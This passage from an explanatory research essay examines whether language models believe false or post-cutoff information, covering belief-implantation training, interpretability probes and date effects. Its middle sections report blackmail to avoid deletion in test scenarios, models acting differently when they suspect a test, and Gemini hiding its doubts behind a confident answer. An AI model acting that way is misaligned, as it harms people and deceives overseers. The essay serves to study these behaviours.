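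The second method added reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted as though the tagged fact were true and never mentioned the tag or system prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. Otherwise it received 0.

The main measure, the *belief rate*, counts answers in the same way. For example, one tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked for the company's age, a trained model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the 1995 founding, and calculated 28 years, taking the current year as 2023. This counts as belief, whereas an answer of 28 years "according to the provided facts" would not.

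Most of the results are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Before training, its belief rate on simple questions was 0.09. After training with the first method, the rate for facts outside the training set was 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. On questions that required several steps of reasoning from the fact, the model came close to models trained separately on each fact. Facts about events after the training cutoff were an exception, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt.

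The effect also carried over to 50 false claims from two public datasets, such as "Kuching is a province of Taiwan". After reinforcement learning, models from three families accepted 74–100% of them without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger also replaced the one-sentence facts in the tag with news articles or policy documents, much like the story about Reyes. With the first method, this lowered Qwen3-8B's belief rate from 0.77 to about 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the rate was at least 0.69 in every format.

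The beliefs were weaker when someone challenged them. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure, then insisted that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The original model still held the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% after the first method and 55% after reinforcement learning. Models trained separately on each fact did better, both in this test and on questions that took the true version for granted. Reinforcement learning made the tagged model slightly worse at those questions.

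### Belief or following the tag

A high belief rate could mean that the model has learned to act on the tag without mentioning it. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this is possible, especially after reinforcement learning, which directly rewarded the model for not citing its source. Results for the larger Qwen3.6-27B give another reason for doubt. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on the false facts about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

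To look for hidden disbelief, they used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates a model's internal activations into the words they point toward. They counted how many of the top ten words at each position were words like "false" or "mistaken". Just after a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true one. The model trained with the first method averaged 0.013 after a false fact and 0.010 after a true one, which is evidence that the training did more than hide the model's disbelief.

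But in another test, the count for false statements outside the tag also fell, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Training had weakened the signal in general, not only for facts the model was supposed to accept. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so an outdated lens doesn't explain the drop. After the first method, a fact's count did not predict whether the model would hold on to that fact when challenged.

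The training objective fits a record-modeling predictor well. In training, the documents that followed a tagged false fact were always written as if it were true, so a predictor of those documents should learn to continue in the same way. The result resembles an event conditional, because the model works out consequences as if the fact were true. But those consequences come from documents that language models wrote about an imagined world, and there is no check outside the documents on whether they would really follow.

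### Fiction, puzzle or test

Other research examines how current models interpret improbable prompts. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model in three sets of contrived scenarios, including ones about falsifying medical records and blackmailing an executive to avoid deletion. Another language model read Gemini's full reasoning and classified how Gemini interpreted each scenario.

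Gemini behaved unethically less often than its average when it reasoned that the scenario was a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. The same text can therefore lead to opposite actions, depending on how the model explains why the text exists. The team had no direct evidence that the explanation caused the behavior.

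In a similar blackmail scenario, Sutradhar and Roger gave their trained 27-billion-parameter model a tagged fact stating that the scenario was real, to try to reduce any suspicion that it was a test. The model committed blackmail in 8 of 120 runs with the fact and 13 of 120 without it, which is no clear difference. Even without the fact, the model had seldom mentioned that it might be in a test, so there was little suspicion to remove.

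True reports can also look like fiction. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about news it had found through web search. For one question, about the US vice president hosting a talk show, the reasoning described the search results as almost certainly simulated and the question as a test, despite several corroborating articles. It also included a plan to answer as though the results were real, so a reader who saw only the final answer would not have known about the doubt. These examples come from a single user, so they don't show how often this happens.

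A model can also treat a real event as false. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* describes a *Wired* test in which ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, hours after the capture. The event was unlikely given the training data, and the model had no newer information.

### Instructions and roles

Assistant models may also go along with a false premise because a user asked them to. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open models short lists of facts to turn into sentences. Some lists were true, some had names or dates swapped to make them false, and some contained invented entities. The best models identified the kind of list correctly only about 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

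The models wrote up the false lists almost as faithfully as the true ones. On a five-point scale, the average difference was 0.05, smaller than the judging model's own bias toward true statements. Telling the models to treat every item as authoritative changed almost nothing, probably because they were already doing so. There were exceptions, such as when a list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620.

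Models can copy a false premise more easily than they can reason from it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when a premise contradicted what a model had learned. The models sometimes followed the premise and sometimes the stored fact, so the result doesn't favor either predictor.

Internal measurements might show whether a model accepts a premise or only plays along, but the two main studies disagree. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. With a system prompt alone, the model adopted the character's identity in every test. But its representation of false claims the character would have believed changed little, as measured by a probe trained to distinguish true from false statements.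 Even further training on 300 in-character answers moved the probe's scores for these claims only 5% of the way from the typical score for a false statement to that for a true one.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes in Google's Gemma 3. After a conversation in which the model appeared to promote the spiritual power of chakras, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, and its internal signal for factual answers on the topic reversed. General science questions were barely affected. The signal hardly moved when the prompt contained a science fiction story, which a user had openly requested, about a civilization inside the sun.

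Lampinen and colleagues measured the signal at the model's own yes-or-no answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed the claims in the user's message. This probably doesn't fully explain their different results, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with the claims in the model's turn. The models and topics also differed. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model argue both sides of a debate, the signal switched with each change of side, which suggests that it partly depends on the role the model is playing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn more generally that it can be unclear whether a prompt makes a model lie or changes what it believes.

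### Outputs that separate the predictors

The table applies these results to the story about Reyes.

| Output | World-modeling predictor | Record-modeling predictor | Assistant following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with Reyes's victory speech | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives Holt as the winner within the story | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Accurately summarizes what the story states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
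| Names Holt when asked who really won | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A summary fits both predictors because an accurate summary of a false story repeats the story's claims. The answer to the last question also fits both, because an accurate record of the real election names Holt. Only the first two outputs can distinguish the predictors, and the first can do so only in a base model. An assistant may continue the story because a user asked it to.

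A correction is also less conclusive than it looks. Llama 4 Scout's answer of 1620 could have come from knowledge of the battle, but 1620 is the year that usually appears near the battle's name in text. A model that ignored the prompt and repeated the most common date would make the same correction. Assistant training may also teach models to correct users' mistakes.

A tester could therefore give a base model the opening of the Reyes story twice, once under a newspaper's name and once under the name of an alternate-history forum, stopping each time partway through a sentence about the certified winner. A world-modeling predictor should complete both sentences with Holt, while a record-modeling predictor should usually complete both with Reyes. As it continues, the record-modeling predictor should also produce more signs of fiction, such as chapter headings or readers' comments on the plot,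 in the forum version than in the newspaper version. To check that the model isn't ignoring the prompt, the tester could also ask it to complete a sentence about where the story sets the victory party.

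## Prompts dated after the training data ends

The story about Reyes contradicts what the model learned about the election. A page dated after the training cutoff may not contradict anything the model learned, because the model has no records from that time. Suppose a base model's training data ends in December 2025, and its prompt is the start of a newspaper column dated August 2030. The column breaks off just before naming the winner of that summer's World Cup.

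The model could forecast what a columnist will write in August 2030. Over many samples, it would then name each team about as often as that team is likely to win. It could instead write what a present-day author would write while pretending to be in 2030. That author might pick today's favorite, or an underdog whose victory makes a better story. Hubinger and colleagues describe this second response as simulating a counterfactual present, a version of today in which somebody has written the page.

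They are undecided about which response is better. A forecast of what an AI safety research website will publish in 2050 could give researchers useful results decades early. But by then AI systems with harmful aims might be writing some of the posts. A model that stays in the present is less exposed to that danger, but it will mostly produce what somebody could plausibly write now.

### Where the recording process stops

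A world-modeling predictor should forecast the real winner, since an accurate column from August 2030 would name them. The right continuation for a record-modeling predictor depends on when it expects the recording process to end. If it expects crawlers to still be collecting pages in 2030, it should forecast what the columnist will write, including any mistakes. If it expects the data to include nothing written after December 2025, it should continue the column as the work of someone who wrote earlier and invented the date.

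Suppose that one page in a million carries a date years ahead of its writing, because it is fiction, a prediction or a misprint. Suppose also that if the data does extend to 2030, one page in 20 will be a genuine page from that year. If h is the probability that the data extends that far, the probability that a page dated 2030 is genuine is roughly

0.05 × h ÷ (0.05 × h + 0.000001).

| Probability that the data extends to 2030 (h) | Probability that the column is genuine |
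|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |

A model that is even slightly unsure when data collection stops will therefore produce a forecast. Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons for a model to be unsure. Training data comes from many dates, so it would not be strange for it to include later ones, and developers sometimes train a finished model further on newer text. But every page in the training data with a date after the cutoff came from someone who was pretending, predicting or mistaken. A model that treated those pages as genuine would predict them slightly worse, so training slightly favors a model that treats them as not genuine.

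### An authenticity test from 2023

In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that the models of the time mostly wrote as if from the present. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when its instructions set the text in a later year. In a small test, the researchers showed text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, excerpts from newspaper articles with different dates and asked whether each excerpt was authentic. The model often accepted an article dated before 2022 but rejected the same article with a later date, even when nothing obvious in the text pointed to a particular year.

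The results were irregular. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when the date was 2100. It also missed plain clues, accepting an article about the Democrats' success in midterm elections in years without midterms, and one about snowy weather in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues write only that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They had planned to include an example of a future date changing a model's answer, but removed it because the effect wasn't clearly real.

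Even a regular pattern would have been hard to interpret. In January 2023, every newspaper article dated 2050 was fake, so "inauthentic" was the right answer for any model. The test measured whether the model treated the date as real, but a model could reject the date when asked about it and still write a forecast when continuing the article.

### Dates and time order in training

Hubinger and colleagues think developers could probably train a model to forecast even if it doesn't do so by default. One way is to train it on text in chronological order, so that it has seen only earlier text and must predict later text. Forecasting next month's news would then be the same task it was trained on. But each new batch of text is usually only slightly later than the last, so the model gets little practice at predicting years ahead.

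The other way is to label every document with its true date as well as its web address, so that a prompt could carry a date in 2030. Ideally the labels would appear at random points in the text, and the model would learn to predict them too. A tester could then insert a label's opening marker after the unfinished World Cup column and see which date the model fills in. A date in 2030 would mean that the model treats the column as genuine, and a date in 2025 would mean that it treats the column as fake.

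Researchers have tried parts of both ideas, mostly for other purposes. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), which predates the proposal, trained a model on text with its date. On questions about facts that change, the model's performance declined more gradually than that of a model without dates. *TiMoE* (2025) gives its model a date as a separate input and switches off the components trained on text from after that date. This improved results on time-sensitive questions by about 3% compared with other models of similar size.

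*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) also tested web addresses, placing each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text for the first 90% of training. It did not train the model to predict the domain name, because early experiments suggested that doing so slightly hurt performance. That training would have let testers ask the model to predict where a text came from.

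The evidence on ordering training data by time is about how quickly models learn. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) compared pretraining runs that ordered and dated their data differently. In each pair of models with 110 million parameters, one learned a changed or new fact in 20–52% fewer training steps than the other.

*Time-R1* (2025) directly trained a model whose original knowledge ended in 2023 on a form of forecasting. Its developers used reinforcement learning on 7,000 real news articles from January to July 2024 and on invented articles for the following seven months. They then gave the model headlines and summaries of real news from those seven months and had it predict the dates. The headlines already described what happened, so the model had to predict only when, whereas the World Cup column gives the date and leaves the event to be predicted.

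None of these results shows whether a date marker of 2030 would produce a forecast. The model would never have seen a genuine marker for that year and would have to extrapolate from earlier ones.

### The year implied by a verb

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that the verbs a model predicts show which year it treats as the present. They gave base models openings such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2027 there". For each year, they compared the probability that the next word is "was" or "were" with the probability that it is "is", "are" or "will". The model's *implied year* is the first year for which the past tense is less likely. In every model, these five verbs together accounted for over 90% of the next-word probability on average.

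For 13 base models, the implied year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It matched the cutoff year for four models, was one or two years early for eight, and was one year late for one. The method from *Dated Data*, which relies on how well a model predicts text from different periods, was off by an average of 2.71 years for the same models.

The implied year comes from the model's training text. The open model OLMo2-7B had an implied year of 2022 after its first stage of pretraining and 2024 after its second, which used a different mix of text. The year implied by simple counts of how often each tense follows "In [year] there" also moved, from 2020 in the first mix to 2024 in the second. The researchers also found a single direction in OLMo2-7B's activations that carries the year's effect on the verb. When they replaced its value with the value from another year,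 the tense changed to match.

Tests of what models know about events give much less consistent results. When given "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028, the models were still more likely to continue in the past tense. In another test, base models completed sentences about the most recent Nobel laureates, Olympic hosts and similar facts. They gave the answer that was current at the training cutoff only 4% of the time, and one that had been correct earlier 81% of the time.

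The researchers also asked for the current year directly. Across ten prompts, the base version of OLMo2-1B gave years averaging 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first stage of assistant training, it gave 2023 every time. When the researchers removed all years from the assistant training data, it gave 2021 every time, and when they shifted every year in the data, its answer shifted by about the same amount. The *declared year* therefore depends heavily on assistant training.

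They then stated a different year in the system prompt, trying 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The table shows how often each model's declared and implied years exactly matched the stated one.

| Model | Declared year matches | Implied year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, after training with a year in its system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
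| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

For OLMo2-1B, 1.7% is 6 of the 351 years. Its implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched those six without usefully responding to the prompt. Qwen3.5 27B did much better, so a stated year can affect the tense in some models. Further training on text with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight cases. Editing the weights that link years to tenses brought the implied year within six years of the target in all eight, but left the declared year at 2022 or 2023.

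These results aren't evidence for either response to the World Cup column. A columnist in 2030 would write "In 2027 there was", and so would a competent present-day author pretending to be in 2030. A model that continues with "will" isn't using the stated year, so it matches neither writer. Even a model that gets the tense right could name an event that no forecaster would expect. The researchers also put the year in an assistant's instructions rather than on a dated page. A closer test would place a 2030 date above a news story and have a base model continue a sentence that begins "In 2027 there".

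The study shows that pretraining leaves a boundary near the cutoff in the model's use of language. A predictor that models records would need some such boundary to rule out that a page dated 2030 is genuine, but a model with that boundary could still forecast what happens after it.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Assistant models often receive text written after their training cutoff, because users paste in recent news and search tools retrieve it. On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to persuade the model that the year was 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it replied that he was trying to trick it.

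Karpathy's own account appears in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. The model argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-generated and pointed to tiny details in image thumbnails as proof. Karpathy then realized he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model found the news, accepted the date and apologized.

Users have reported similar behavior in other versions. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, the model's reasoning described dates in 2025 as far in the future and blamed the user's system clock. Another post, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, describes Gemini inventing web links in Google's coding tool and then explaining why it had treated 2026 as the future. In the case of the vice president's talk show, in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning treated even its own search results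 as simulated. These are single conversations, so they show that the problem recurred but not how common it was.

One explanation is that dates after the cutoff appeared in training only in fiction, forecasts and mistakes. A model that had learned this would mistake a real article from 2025 for one of these. However, the model rejected the articles Karpathy supplied and accepted those the search tool found, although both sets came from the same period, so the date alone can't explain the difference. The model seems to have trusted the search tool more than the user, although the talk show example shows that Gemini does not always trust search results.

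Another explanation is that assistant training taught the model to be suspicious. Such training may include artificial scenarios and users who try to mislead the model, and Gemini does sometimes reason that a contrived scenario is a test. Assistant training may also make a model more certain of the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that base models gave no consistent answer about the current year, while the assistant versions consistently gave one year, with about ten times the confidence. A model that is certain the year is 2024 should be more likely to call an article from 2025 a fake. But this evidence comes from two small models by a different developer.

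The episode may also have had more ordinary causes. Karpathy suspected that he had an early version of Gemini with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt gave an old date, the model had some reason to rely on it over what a user said. Gemini 3 Pro was also unusually likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. On a test of factual knowledge, it did so in 88% of the cases where it failed to give a correct answer, compared with 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

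This reluctance matters because a training cutoff explains only why a model lacks information about an event, not why it denies the event instead of answering that it doesn't know. Columbia Journalism Review reports that *Wired* nonetheless called ChatGPT's denial that the United States had captured Venezuela's president "expected behavior" for a model with a cutoff.

Gemini's training data contained no later text, which probably explains why its replies treated the news as strange. Assistant training more likely explains why they disputed it so firmly. Google could test this by giving the base and assistant versions of the same model the same genuine articles from after the cutoff. If only the assistant version treated them as fakes, assistant training would be the cause.

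Newer models still often mistake genuine news from after their training data ends for fabrication. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, 975 news passages one at a time, along with a date to treat as the present, and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The models answered yes for 92–100% of the fabricated passages, but also for 20–68% of the genuine ones (46% overall). If one passage in 100 were fabricated, about 98% of the passages the models flagged would be genuine.

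Asking whether news is fabricated may itself make the models suspicious, so this result doesn't show that they would reject the news without prompting. When they made forecasts with a fabricated article among their sources, they tended to follow the article. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues' models could identify forged documents as false but still learned the claims in them.

### Checking a forecast after the date has passed

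Once the World Cup is over, anyone can compare the model's column with the result. One tournament would prove little, because a present-day author might guess correctly. Suppose instead that there are 20 tournaments after the cutoff, each with a favorite that has a 20% chance of winning. A model that forecasts gives the favorite 20%. A model that imitates present-day authors gives it 60%, because most of them would choose the favorite. On the question of whether the favorite wins, their average log losses are

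forecast: −0.2 × ln 0.2 − 0.8 × ln 0.8 = 0.50 nats

pretense: −0.2 × ln 0.6 − 0.8 × ln 0.4 = 0.84 nats.

After one tournament, the imitating model has a 20% chance of being ahead. After 20 tournaments, its chance falls to about 3%.

A high loss could also mean that the model is forecasting badly. To rule this out, testers could ask the same model directly for the favorite's chance of winning. If it answers 20% but names the favorite in 60% of its 2030 columns, it has a forecast that it doesn't use in the columns. Testers could make this comparison before anyone knows the results.

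However, a good score would not show whether the model predicts events or records. For most events, a forecast of the result is the same as a forecast of the newspaper's account of it. The two forecasts differ when the record will be wrong in a foreseeable way, as with the jump in the official rent index in April 2026.

Testers don't have to wait until 2030, because some models have much earlier cutoffs. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes 12 models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) offers an assistant model whose training text ends in 1999, which leaves over two decades of later events to test it on. A tester could give one of these models a page dated five years after its cutoff and compare the continuation with what newspapers printed. The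 models are small, so a poor forecast might reflect limited ability, and asking directly about probabilities would again be a useful control.

Historians have a related problem when they ask a modern model to write as if from the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a request for a "Victorian" opinion tends to produce stilted remarks about propriety. These remarks reflect a present-day author's idea of 1870, much as the invented column would reflect a present-day author's idea of 2030. For the past, researchers can measure the difference because the real texts exist. *Chronologic* has 866 questions about 1831 to 1930 and takes nearly all its answers from books, letters, newspapers and other writing of the time.

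Talkie 1930, a 13-billion-parameter base model trained only on old text, chose the right missing words or sentence 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for Talkie web, a model of the same size. But commercial models did better than the models trained on old text at open-ended writing. Restricting the training data to a period can therefore improve a model's predictions of what people wrote then, but it doesn't guarantee convincing new text.

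### When the answers leak into the test

In any test on past events, the model's training data may include the outcomes. Suppose the imitating model from the tournament example had been trained on the results of 8 of the 20 tournaments and predicted those correctly with near certainty. Its total log loss would be about 12 × 0.84, or 10 nats, the same as the forecasting model's 20 × 0.50, so the leaked results would make it appear to forecast equally well.

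A model told to ignore what it knows about later events may still reveal it. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, asked models to answer as if from an earlier date. In one example, a model asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 mentions that Elon Musk later bought it and renamed it X. Stronger models know more about later events, so they leak them more fluently.

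The instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. Instructions also worked better before the question than after it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models respond to phrasing and do not check whether each fact was available at the time. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models to criticize answers that used later information. Compared with baseline methods, this lowered the average rate of leakage by 42 percentage points in the smaller model and 38 in the larger one.

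These figures need care when the question is about a single event. Ding and colleagues count a leak whenever the model's answer matches an outcome from after the stated date. A good forecaster would match some outcomes without having seen them, so a match doesn't show whether the model predicted the outcome or remembered it. A model of similar ability whose training actually ended at that date would provide a baseline, because its correct answers could come only from forecasting or luck.

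In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text available at each point in time and used them to predict the next day's stock returns from financial news. One of these models produced about as much return for the risk as leading models without that restriction. The researchers infer that leakage gave the other models only a modest advantage, but add that the size of the effect depends on the model and the task. In their setup, a separate prediction model used the language model's output and could compensate for weaker language understanding, so leakage might matter more when the language model makes the forecast itself.

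Search tools can leak answers even to a model with an early cutoff. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tests forecasting systems by replaying news from March 2025 to May 2026, letting each system search only articles dated up to the day of the forecast. The developers take each article's date from the page's publication or modification data or, if there is none, from the time a crawler collected the page. They also screen the questions for signs of the answer. But newspapers sometimes update a story without changing its date. If a newspaper adds the final score to a match preview and keeps the old date, a search limited to articles from before the match could still return the result.
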